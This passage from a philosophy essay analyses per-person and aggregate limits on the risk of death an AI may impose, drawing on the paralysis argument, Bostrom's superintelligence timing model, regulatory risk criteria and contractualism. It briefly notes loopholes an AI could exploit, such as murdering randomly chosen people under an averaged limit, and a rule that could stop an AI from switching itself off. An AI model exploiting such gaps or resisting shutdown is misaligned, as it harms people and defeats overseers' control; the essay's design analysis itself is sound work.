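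MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar conclusion by considering changes in who is born. They think chaos theory is a distraction, because chaotic systems are often quite stable on a large scale. If you delay the traffic on your way to buy milk, a different person may be born, who will drive a car, meet people and have children. Some of the people that person and their descendants meet will die in crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will avoid crashes that would have killed them.

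They compare this to a sealed box containing a pair of magic dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar and the dice roll. A roll below the average saves someone's life, and any other roll kills someone. They think that anyone who believes in ordinary constraints on harming must not shake the box, and that driving to the supermarket is much the same.

The doctrine of doing and allowing is not enough by itself to support their conclusion. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you can reach five people before the tide drowns them only by driving over somebody on a narrow path. You would kill one person but also actively save five, so the principle that killing is worse than letting die can't explain why this is wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore add a harm-benefit asymmetry, which holds that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving them equal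 benefits. If both principles hold, the unforeseeable deaths you cause weigh more than the unforeseeable lives you save, and more than the deaths you allow by staying at home, so you should do as little as possible.

They call this the paralysis argument and don't expect anyone to act on it. They think the most promising way to avoid paralysis is to devote your life to improving the very long-run future, because the good you can expect to do there could be large enough to justify the harm.

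### Replies to the paralysis argument

An AI under the per-person constraint cannot use that reply, because the constraint applies whatever good the action would do. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* offers another reply that depends on benefits. It points out that having a child also leads to countless unpredictable harms, yet few people who believe in constraints think it wrong to have children. They presumably think the benefits are large enough, and they could think the same about driving to the supermarket. St. Jules's rule does not allow this reply either.

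Other replies would narrow the kind of harm the constraint covers. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, reports a suggestion by David O'Brien that constraints might apply only to harm that people intend or use as a means to something else. A driver who goes out for milk doesn't intend any of the distant deaths. The post concedes that the constraint would then not cover cases like the man on the narrow path, whose death the driver foresees but doesn't intend.

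Nye had already argued against giving intention so much weight. Suppose you can save five people who need organs either by cutting up one healthy person or by driving over four people stuck in the road between you and some medicine. If only intended harm counts, you should drive over the four. Nye calls it narcissistic to kill three more people to avoid intending harm. An AI forbidden only from intending harm could run over anyone in its path.

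MacAskill and Mogensen give a counterexample to excluding deaths that come about through a long chain of events. An illusionist's box contains millions of hidden mechanisms, and nobody knows how it works, but if you press the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row dies. You have killed that person, however complicated the machinery. Excluding deaths that other people's choices bring about doesn't help either. An arms trader shouldn't sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if the dictator would buy them from somebody else.

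The philosopher James Lenman thinks that we can ordinarily disregard effects that no conscientious person could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that if "foresee" means that the effect is probable enough, there must be some probability below which an effect stops mattering, and they doubt that one cut-off could fit every case. For example, someone willing to press a button with a tiny chance of killing one person should reconsider on learning that it has the same chance of killing a million. Unruh objects that the harms are foreseeable in another sense, because you can be fairly sure that your actions will kill someone even though you can't know whom.

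Nye makes a similar point against applying constraints only above a certain probability. He argues that, over a lifetime, the chance of causing deaths through butterfly effects exceeds any plausible threshold. That is the chance of killing anyone at all, and a limit on it would paralyse an AI. St. Jules's rule limits the risk to each person separately, so Nye's argument doesn't apply to it directly.

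The reply closest to St. Jules's depends on whether the action makes any particular person worse off in expectation. When you drive to the supermarket, you are as likely to prevent a stranger's death as to cause it through some unforeseeable chain of events. Your prospects improve a little and nobody's get worse, so nobody seems to have grounds for complaint.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that when an action doesn't raise anyone's risk in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In her example, a loose rock on the rail of a motorway bridge is likely to fall soon, and Ann swaps it for an identical rock that is just as likely to fall. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. If it kills a driver, he dies because of the rock Ann put there, but she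 did not raise any driver's risk in advance. Unruh compares the swap to shuffling a deck of cards, and thinks the long-run effects of everyday actions are similar.

Someone could answer that Ann should still care that she will have killed a driver. Unruh replies with a case in which a demon forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to fire a gun with very many chambers at a sleeping stranger's hand. If the near certainty of causing distant deaths counts against driving, you should probably shoot at the stranger, which she finds implausible.

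MacAskill and Mogensen had rejected the appeal to each person's prospects because of an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, but buying it still seems wrong.

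Unruh responds that the constraint should apply to each type of harm separately. A company whose product causes one cancer and prevents another still raises people's risk of the first. Similarly, the ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over, even though it lowers their overall risk of death. Driving to the supermarket has no such effect. If St. Jules adopted her proposal, the AI would have to compare the chances of each cause of death separately. This might forbid too much, because an operation that cures a cancer also carries a risk of death under anaesthetic. Whether an action is allowed would also depend on how finely the designer divides causes of death. Unruh lets a town buy an ordinary extra ambulance if it trains its drivers well enough to cancel out the added crashes, which treats all ambulance crashes as one type of harm.

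The per-person constraint can deal with part of Kamm's case without dividing up causes of death. If the ambulance's AI applies the rule each time it acts, it may not run over the pedestrian in front of it, because that would raise her chance of dying from almost nothing to nearly 100%. The rule could still permit another AI to recommend buying the ambulance, since at that point nobody in the town faces a higher risk than before.

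### Whether it helps to name a person

Shah withdrew the objection because St. Jules answered that the rule is checked for one named person at a time, such as John Doe. Whether Shah should have withdrawn it depends on which reading of the rule St. Jules meant.

The answer works on the distribution reading. If the AI has no idea whether its action will put John Doe in the path of a car or keep him out of it, his chance of being dead by any given date is the same with or without the action. Unforeseeable effects cancel out, leaving only the foreseeable ones. If the AI sets the traffic lights so that cars go faster past John Doe's house, it can expect his risk to rise, and the rule applies as usual.

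Another comment on the forum essay defends a notion of causation that fits this reading. The commenter writes that people who blame carbon emissions for a flood in Lisbon mean that emissions made such extreme rain more likely. The commenter contrasts this with a trivial sense in which almost everything causes the flood, because any different world history would have led to different rain there.

St. Jules's answer can fail on the paired reading. If an action completely reshuffles the events that determine when people die, John Doe's dates of death with and without the action are like two independent draws from the same set of possible dates. Each is equally likely to come first, so the action has about a one-half chance of making him die earlier. The same is true of everyone else.

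A complete reshuffle is extreme, because a small change in the traffic does not affect many of the diseases that kill people. So suppose that the action reshuffles only deaths on the road. MacAskill and Mogensen put the number of deaths in US motor vehicle crashes at about 100 a day. That is 36,500 a year in a country of some 330 million people, which amounts to about 0.9% of people over an eighty-year life. (They also cite figures on which a US motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. This gives a motorist roughly a 1% chance of ever being in a fatal crash.)

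If John Doe's luck on the road with the action is independent of his luck without it, the probability that he dies in a crash only if the AI acts is

> 0.9% × 99.1% ≈ 0.89%

This is nearly ninety times a limit of one in 10,000. The paired probability exceeds the limit even if the action reshuffles the traffic for only one year, because his average risk of dying in a crash is about 1.1 in 10,000 per year.

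The AI might doubt that its action would ever affect the roads where John Doe lives. But assuming the effects would last his whole life, it could act only if it put the chance of affecting those roads below about one in ninety. The country might still have 100 road deaths a day whatever the AI does, while the action changes which 100 people die. The paired reading counts everyone who dies in place of somebody else, so the fact that chaotic systems can be stable on a large scale doesn't solve the problem. Shah therefore withdrew his objection too soon if St. Jules meant the paired reading, which fits St. Jules's wording better.

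The paired reading could even stop an AI from switching itself off. If the AI's default is to wait for the next request, switching off counts as an action, and it might have small effects. For example, an engineer might join the morning traffic to come in and restart the machine. If these effects change who dies on the roads over a year, the rule forbids switching off. Making switching off the default would solve this, but the rule might then forbid waiting.

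A designer might avoid this problem by giving the AI a simple model of the world that leaves out distant traffic. John Doe's two dates of death would then be the same in the model, and the AI could act. But the rule would become stricter as the model became more detailed. If the AI learned how the effects of its actions spread through traffic, but not whom they would help or hurt, it would have to stop doing things it had been free to do.

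## Limits on each person's risk and limits on total deaths or average life expectancy

St. Jules's formula never adds one person's risk to another's, so it permits a road junction where engineers expect somebody to die. His suggested extra limits, on earlier deaths for random people or on average life expectancy, would fill this gap. But an AI that followed only one of these extra limits could murder someone without breaking it.

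### Four limits on the same action

Number the people an action might affect from 1 to N, and write d_i for the rise in person i's risk of earlier death. Suppose for now that the action can only bring deaths forward, like the demolition with the night watchman inside, so that the paired and distribution readings agree. A designer could forbid the action unless it meets one of these conditions:

> Each person's risk: the largest d_i ≤ p
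>
> Expected deaths: d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N ≤ D
>
> Any death: P(at least one person dies earlier) ≤ q
>
> Average life expectancy: (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N) / N ≤ e

Here h_i is the amount of life that person i loses on average, compared with inaction. The limits on expected deaths and average life expectancy are aggregate constraints because they sum or average over everyone. The limit on any death is an any-death constraint, which applies regardless of who dies or how many others do.

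The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this Boole's inequality, and it puts three of the quantities in order:

> largest d_i ≤ P(at least one person dies earlier) ≤ d_1 + … + d_N ≤ N × largest d_i

If an AI keeps expected deaths below one in 10,000, the chance that anybody dies is also below one in 10,000, and so is each person's risk. A per-person constraint with p at one in 10,000 guarantees much less about the total, because in a world of 8.2 billion people it allows a single action to cause up to 820,000 expected deaths.

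Engineers use the same inequality for machines that can fail in many ways. Suppose a drone has to fly past a hundred trees with at most a 1% chance of hitting at least one of them. Engineers call this requirement a joint chance constraint. The overall chance of a collision can be hard to calculate, because a gust that pushes the drone towards one tree may push it away from the next. An individual chance constraint for each tree is easier to check. If the drone's chance of hitting each tree is at most 0.01%, its chance of hitting at least one is at most 1%, however the risks are related.

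A designer could turn a per-person constraint into an any-death constraint in the same way only by making p extremely small. To keep the chance of any death among 8.2 billion people below one in 10,000, p would have to be about one in 82 trillion, which is lower than the risk of dying on any car journey.

Boole's inequality gives only an upper limit on the chance that somebody dies, and the true chance also depends on whether people would die together. Suppose an AI runs the gas supply for a village of 1,000 people and exposes each of them to a one in 10,000 risk of death, for a total of 0.1 expected deaths. If the danger is leaks in separate houses, and the villagers' risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is about 9.5%. If the danger is an explosion that would kill the whole village, the chance is 0.01%. An any-death constraint of 1% would therefore forbid the risk of leaks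 but permit the risk of an explosion. The per-person constraint and the limit on expected deaths treat the two dangers alike. Someone who thinks losing a whole village at once is especially bad would need a further limit on large accidents.

### What an average hides

Killing a person who would have lived another 40 years takes away about 1.26 billion seconds of life. Spread over 8.2 billion people, that is about 0.15 seconds each. If the limit e is one second, an AI can kill six people without exceeding it, and if e is one day, it can kill about 560,000.

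A smaller e would help, but the AI could still make up for killings by lengthening other lives. One second of average life expectancy worldwide is about 260 years of life in total. A drug that gives seven patients 40 more years each adds slightly more than that, 280 years. If the AI's plan is to find this drug and also murder six healthy people with 40 years left each, the murders take away 240 years. Average life expectancy still rises, so no limit on how far it may fall would rule out the plan.

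A limit on expected deaths has the same problem if it lets d_i be negative for people whom the action makes safer. The seven patients would then cancel out the six victims. The designer can avoid this by counting only the increases:

> max(d_1, 0) + max(d_2, 0) + … + max(d_N, 0) ≤ D

The drug's benefits then can't offset deaths the AI causes. On the paired reading of d_i, an action that reshuffles who dies on American roads would count as nearly three million expected deaths, more than any sensible D would permit. On the distribution reading, the reshuffle adds nothing to the total.

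The designer also has to decide whose remaining years of life to average. If the average covers only survivors, the AI can raise it by killing people in their eighties, who have fewer years left than most. To prevent this, the designer has to average over the same people with and without the action, counting zero years for anyone the action kills.

The per-person constraint avoids these problems with targeted killing. If the AI is certain to kill somebody who would otherwise have lived, that person's d_i is 1, so the rule forbids the killing at any p below 1, regardless of how many other people there are or what the AI does for them.

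### Small risks to very many people

The per-person constraint fails when an action slightly raises the risk of death for very many people. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and a change to the way it answers medical questions raises each user's risk of death by one in a million. If p is also one in a million, the change complies with the constraint even though it would kill about 1,200 people.

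Both aggregate constraints would rule out this change. It would cause 1,200 expected deaths, far above a limit of one. If each user had 40 years left, it would also lower the world's average life expectancy by about three minutes, far more than a limit of one second, which would permit six murders.

Lowering p doesn't solve the problem. To keep expected deaths among the users below one, p would have to be about one in 1.2 billion, and then the chatbot couldn't tell a single hiker how to get up a mountain. A risk of one in a million is reasonable when it falls on one hiker, and the same risk to each of a billion people causes a disaster. So the designer needs a second number. (An AI that picks its murder victims at random can exploit the same gap on purpose.)

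The second limit can also forbid useful things. Suppose an AI plans to move an ambulance station. The move raises the risk of death by one in a million for 20,000 people who would live further away, and lowers it by the same amount for 200,000 people who would live closer. It causes 0.02 expected deaths and prevents 0.2. If the AI counts only increases in risk and D is one in 10,000, the limit forbids the move, and it would forbid almost any other change to a public service for the same reason.

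It may be better to let the AI subtract the deaths it prevents from the deaths it causes, while keeping the per-person constraint. It could then move the ambulance station, because nobody's risk goes up by much and fewer people die overall. The per-person constraint would still forbid it from killing six named people to pay for a drug that saves seven.

### Life expectancy without averaging

Unlike St. Jules's formula, a limit on average life expectancy averages across people and counts years gained as well as years lost. The second difference matters even when only one person is involved.

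Take a woman with 40 years left who could have an operation. It has a 1% chance of killing her immediately and otherwise adds five years to her life. Her life expectancy with the operation is

> 0.99 × 45 = 44.55 years

so she gains about four and a half years. But a 1% chance of immediate death is ten times a limit of one in 1,000, and the per-person constraint forbids an AI surgeon to operate, unless the designer adds an exception for consent. The distribution reading doesn't help here, as it did with the treatment that lowered a patient's risk from 1.0% to 0.8%. The operation makes her more likely to be dead tomorrow, even though it makes her more likely to be alive in 40 years.

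St. Jules later described versions of the rule that could permit the operation. In July 2021 he commented on a forum post, Pablo (2021), *Mogensen & MacAskill, 'The paralysis argument'*, which linked to MacAskill and Mogensen's argument. He suspected that people who believe in constraints on harm would mostly want them to cover foreseeable effects on each person, and he gave three ways to write such a constraint.

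One of them limits the probability of harming a person to at least a given extent, with a threshold for each extent. This is the per-person constraint with a list of margins. The operation carries a 1% chance of losing 40 years, so it breaks this constraint if the threshold for losing decades is one in 1,000. Another limits each person's expected harm. The operation's expected loss is 0.4 years, or about five months, so a limit of six months would let the AI operate. The last forbids an action only if it leaves somebody worse off in expectation than doing nothing would, perhaps by more than a small margin. The operation easily meets this condition. Killing six people to save seven still violates it, because each of the six is much worse off.

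This last version has the advantages of using life expectancy without averaging across people, but it also permits enormous gambles. If everyone had 40 years left to live, an AI could expose them all to a 50% chance of immediate death as long as the survivors lived another 120 years, because each person's remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 60.

St. Jules also proposed a limit for the whole population. The AI would add up expected harms across all actual and possible people and keep the sum under a threshold that depends on how many actual people it expects there to be. He thought this could handle the case of someone who contributes too much to climate change, which leaves many possible people worse off in expectation. But if the threshold rises in proportion to the population, this is a limit on average harm, and one killing again adds only 0.15 seconds of lost life per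 person. A threshold that stayed fixed or rose more slowly than the population would avoid that. He also allowed for soft thresholds, which much larger benefits could outweigh. These would no longer be constraints in the sense of his original rule.

### Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today would want superintelligence to be launched if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

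His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If P is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

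> (1 − P) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any P below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

No limit on average life expectancy could stop such a launch, because at a P of 96%, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56 even though the launch will almost certainly kill everybody. The version of St. Jules's rule that protects each person's expected value also permits it, at least for people with fewer than 56 years left. The per-person constraint forbids it at any p below 96%, and a limit on expected deaths would forbid it unless the limit exceeded 7.8 billion.

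Bostrom notes that P could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then get the same score as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. If the deaths in the first case are random, each person's risk is also 97% in both cases. But people who care whether humanity survives could hardly be indifferent between them.

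In his next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Before the launch, people die at a rate of m_0 = 1/40 per year, and after a successful one at m_1 = 1/1400. The risk of catastrophe starts at P_0 and falls continuously at a rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

> t = (1/r) × ln( P_0(m_0 + r) / (m_0 − m_1) )

years, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. The risk at that moment is

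> P = (m_0 − m_1) / (m_0 + r)

which doesn't depend on P_0. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P comes to 18.6%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, while about 2% of people would die of something else who would have survived the launch. With a starting risk of 20%, people should wait eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, they should wait a little over nine years. Either way they end up accepting an 18.6% chance that everyone dies, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

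Suppose people left the decision to an AI with a per-person limit of one in 10,000. If the risk started at 20%, the AI would have to wait about 72 years. In Bostrom's model, about 84% of the people alive at the start would die in the meantime. Everyone alive at the start would live another 264 years on average, compared with about 1,120 if the AI launched after eight months. St. Jules's rule doesn't count this loss because the AI only allows those deaths. Anyone who wants the rule to hold in this case has to accept that most people alive today could lose centuries of life, if Bostrom's assumptions are right.

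The average also hides a conflict between the people in it. By the same formula, the best time to launch for a child with 75 years left is when the risk has fallen to about 11%, while for an old man with six years left it is as soon as the risk is below 61%. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch, and thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would probably make the best date earlier. The per-person constraint protects the child and the old man equally, regardless of how much each could gain.

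The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. In a typical case from Bostrom's tables, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then eight months if all years count equally, and 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay is zero. If people also value each additional year a little less than the one before, it is 1.1 years.

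He thinks safety work might go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours building it quickly and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. But he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher one.

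Some critics think Bostrom left out most of what people care about. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years omits people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, which is a consideration on the other side, and that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis. The second point concedes a good deal, because if many people alive today want humanity to continue, even a view that counts only their interests should include that wish.

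Another commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows from one moral view. He said he would not endorse that view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that the calculation fits people's preferences even about their own lives. He guesses that an ordinary person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1% and think the question was mad. Bostrom's later models include some aversion to risk, but with the value he takes from health economics, people should still launch immediately at a 50% risk if safety isn't improving. If Haggstrom is right about ordinary people, a limit on the chance of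 early death matches their preferences better than life expectancy does. Haggstrom gives no survey evidence, though, and someone with a year to live might well answer differently.

### Limits that regulators use

Regulators of dangerous industries often limit both the risk to each person and the total risk to everyone. The US rules for commercial rocket launches set both limits. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Safety criteria* permit a launch only if the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public is at most one in 10,000 and no member of the public has more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. For people who work at neighbouring launch sites, the limits are two in 10,000 and one in 100,000. These limits don't depend on how useful the satellite is. The FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, now licenses all commercial launches under the rules that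 contain them.

Which limit is stricter depends on how many people are at risk. For a single family of four living near the launch pad, the individual limit is stricter, because four risks of one in a million add up to far less than the collective limit of one in 10,000. Once more than 100 people bear the same risk, the collective limit is stricter. To meet it, the chatbot with 1.2 billion users would have to keep each user's risk below about one in 12 trillion.

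A rocket could meet both limits and still be capable of a disaster. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of failing over a city and would then injure or kill 50 people. That is 0.00005 expected casualties, half of what the collective limit allows. The rules therefore also require the operator to plan for any reasonably foreseeable failure. The operator must keep the casualties expected if that failure happens at or below 0.001, have a way to abort the flight, or convince the regulator that the rocket is reliable enough. This requirement deals with the problem of the exploding village, which the other two limits leave open.

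Like the designer of an AI, the FAA had to decide which harms to count together. In 2014 it proposed a single collective limit for falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves from a launch. Unruh's proposal would instead apply the constraint to each type of harm separately. A launch could then come just below each of the three limits and be nearly three times as dangerous overall as a single limit of the same size would allow. The current numbers may change, since SpARC450, a committee on launch licensing, has recommended a review of the risk criteria.

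British and Dutch regulators have used similar pairs of limits for industrial sites. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that workers should ordinarily face, and one in 10,000 as the most that industry should impose on members of the public. It separately called an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. A Dutch decree of 2004 kept homes out of places where a person who stayed there all year would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a nearby plant. For group risk, it set guide values instead of binding limits, with the chance of killing ten or more people below one in 100,000 a year and the chance of killing 100 or more below one in ten million a year. The Dutch values call for an accident that is ten times as deadly to be a hundred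 times as rare, which an ordinary limit on expected deaths would not.

Radiation protection also sets limits for individuals, but it is more cautious about using population totals. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommended in 2007 that members of the public receive no more than one millisievert a year from planned sources, apart from medical treatment. By the commission's estimates, that dose carries roughly a one-in-20,000 risk of fatal cancer. Planners may add up doses across a population to compare ways of protecting it, but the commission advises against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict the number of deaths, because the risk at such doses is too uncertain.

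The same caution applies to an AI that adds up risks across a billion people. If a trial shows that a change to the chatbot raises each user's risk by one in a million, 1,200 is a fair estimate of the deaths. If the AI has only guessed that the increase is between zero and one in a million, its estimate could be anywhere from zero to 1,200 deaths, and it might have to give up a harmless change because of an error in estimating risk that is too small to notice in a single user.

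## The moral case for limiting risk person by person

Under St. Jules's rule, a limit on one person's risk overrides any amount of good, which is hard to justify because so many useful actions carry some risk. The best justification comes from a debate about how an absolute ban on killing should apply to actions that only might kill someone.

### Applying an absolute ban to a risk

Suppose you believe that some kind of action is always wrong, whatever good it would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what you should say about an action that has some probability of being that kind. He considers three answers and thinks they all fail.

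Under zero risk tolerance, any chance that an action violates a constraint is enough to forbid it. Huemer applies this to an absolute ban on breaking promises. For any action, there is a tiny chance that you once promised not to do it and have forgotten, so the ban would forbid every action.

Under maximal risk tolerance, the ban rules out an action only if the action is certain to break it. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply. Even someone who points a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger can't be sure that the gun will fire.

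The threshold view sets a limit in between. A large enough benefit can justify a risk below the limit, but no benefit can justify one above it. According to a text from Stockholm University, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also thought a right against risk would need a threshold to avoid paralysing everyone. St. Jules's rule is a threshold view too, but it requires no benefit for actions below the limit.

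### The two skiers

The main objection to thresholds is that two acts can each fall below the limit while the pair exceeds it. In Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you can't be sure whether he is causing it on purpose. Suppose he counts as innocent if he is causing it unintentionally, and the ban on killing the innocent applies only when the chance of innocence is above 5%. If the chance that he is innocent is 4%, you may shoot.

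Now suppose a second skier on another slope threatens ten other people, and there is a 4% chance that he is innocent too. You may shoot him for the same reason. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

> 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%

Shooting both therefore exceeds the limit, even though you may shoot either one whether or not you shoot the other. You would have to let ten people die because you had already saved ten others.

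Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle applies only when each act is fine whether or not you do the other. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, the principle doesn't apply, because cutting one is fine only if you don't cut the other. The skiers are on separate slopes, so shooting one doesn't affect what happens when you shoot the other.

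Some absolutists would avoid probabilities by forbidding only intentional harm, arguing that people know their own intentions. This doesn't help with the skier, because you clearly intend to shoot him but don't know whether he is innocent. Huemer adds that people might be unaware of some of their intentions.

A defender of the threshold could accept the verdict on the skiers and apply the limit to everything an agent does. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials, partly because many absolutists would let you shoot the skier even if he caused the avalanche by accident. He imagines courts that convict people only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the limit, which is below 0.005% if the limit is 5%. After about a thousand convictions at that level, the chance that the courts had punished at least one innocent person would still pass 5%, and they would have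 to stop convicting people.

If the limit covered only each juror's own verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. A new juror could convict at 95% certainty, but one who had already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent would need about 99%.

### The individualist reply

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold. They argue that the problem with the skiers goes away if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object that there is a 4% chance he is innocent. Shooting the second skier doesn't raise that chance, so it gives the first nothing more to object to, and the same is true the other way round. Neither skier individually faces the 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent. If neither has a strong enough objection to his own shooting,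 nobody has a strong enough objection to shooting both.

This is the strongest philosophical support for a per-person constraint. It explains why St. Jules's formula should test John Doe and Jane Doe separately and never add their risks together. The same reasoning applies in the skier case and in St. Jules's rule, although the skier case involves the certain death of someone who may be innocent, and the rule covers deaths that may not happen.

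The reply works only if the ban exists for the sake of the people it protects. Someone who cares above all about never being a killer has good reason to worry about the 7.84%. So does a company that wants to be able to say its AI has never killed anybody, and it would need an any-death constraint.

Huemer considers a similar view based on individual rights and accepts that it makes some progress with cases like criminal courts, which are nearly certain to punish some innocent people every year but expose each innocent person to only a small risk of punishment. He still rejects the view, because separate risks to the same person can add up and because it can favour killing very many people chosen at random over imposing a slightly larger risk on one man.

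### What people could complain about

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, gives a reason to consider people's objections one at a time. As Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the theory holds that an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. On a natural version of the theory, you compare the strongest complaint any one person has against an option with the strongest complaint any one person has against each alternative.

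Scanlon's best-known example is about Jones, who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Their combined annoyance might outweigh his pain. But no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his, so you should free him.

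Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will suffer. The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante version, which discounts each person's complaint by the probability of the harm. Steuwer describes a vaccine against a disease that would otherwise make all 40 million Californians limp for two months. The vaccine has a one-in-four-million chance of killing each of them, so about ten will die. Lightning is about 22 times as likely to strike a US resident in their lifetime, and most people would accept such a small risk to avoid the limp.

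Frick argues for the vaccine by starting with a single person. If only one Californian were at risk of the disease, you should vaccinate her, because that is best for her. If you then learn that a second person is in the same position, you should vaccinate him too, since his interests don't conflict with hers. You can keep adding people up to 40 million, and no one will have a complaint that the first person didn't have.

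Contractualism supports testing each person's risk separately, but it doesn't support a fixed limit p, because the strength of one person's complaint depends on how it compares with other people's. An ambulance driver might be right to impose a one-in-1,000 risk of death on a pedestrian if only that would save a patient from near-certain death. It might be wrong to impose a one-in-a-million risk on somebody to deliver a parcel a minute sooner. With p at one in 10,000, St. Jules's rule would forbid the driver from saving the patient but allow the faster delivery.

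So a designer who wants an absolute limit needs a further reason. One may be that an AI could overestimate the good it is about to do, or someone could trick it into doing so. Anthropic's hard constraints are partly meant to make Claude predictable in such cases, and a fixed limit on each person's risk would also make an AI more predictable.

### When somebody is certain to die

Ex post contractualism starts from what actually happens to people. Its supporters object that ex ante contractualism lets you discount a death almost to nothing even when you know somebody will die.

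Steuwer takes several examples from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In one, a comet carries a pathogen that will kill millions of people, and the government has two ways to stop it. The first will cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose his leg. The second will place everyone in California under a giant roulette wheel, which will drop a ball and kill exactly one of them. Bob is certain to lose his leg under the first option, while each Californian has a one-in-40-million chance of death under the second, so the wheel is the right choice on the ex ante view. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg, because the person killed by the ball would lose a whole life and is as real as Bob.

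Instead of using the wheel, the government could aim a gun at each of the 40 million Californians, with each gun independently having a one-in-40-million chance of firing. There would be a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. Or the government could release a gas that is almost certainly harmless but has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everyone in the state. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases.

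Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should want to treat the three cases alike, because a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die too. This is difficult in the gas case because all Californians will share the same fate, so even whoever ends up worst off has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying. To outweigh Bob's complaint, you would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints. But if you may do that, it is hard to see why the football fans' complaints shouldn't add up too, in which case Jones would have to wait until the match ends to be rescued.

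On the ex post view, whether a risk is permissible also depends on the size of the group. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical can prevent this at an independent one-in-40-million risk of death for each person. If the state decides for everyone, using the chemical will probably kill somebody, and that person's complaint may be strong enough to rule it out. If each county decides for itself, Santa Barbara, with 450,000 residents, faces only about a 1% chance of a death, so it may be allowed to use the chemical, and so may other counties of that size. Yet each person faces the same risk for the same benefit either way. An any-death constraint has the same flaw, because 100 local AIs could each be allowed to do what a single statewide AI may not.

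James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also warns that the ex post view makes it hard to justify the risks of most public policy. He prefers the ex ante view, but recognises the worry that it may recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

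*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection to the ex ante view, that it can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of permitted risks. St. Jules's rule doesn't cover compensation either. If an AI gives the vaccine and ten people die, the AI has complied with the rule, and whether their families get anything depends on some other principle.

### Does "the person with the gene" count?

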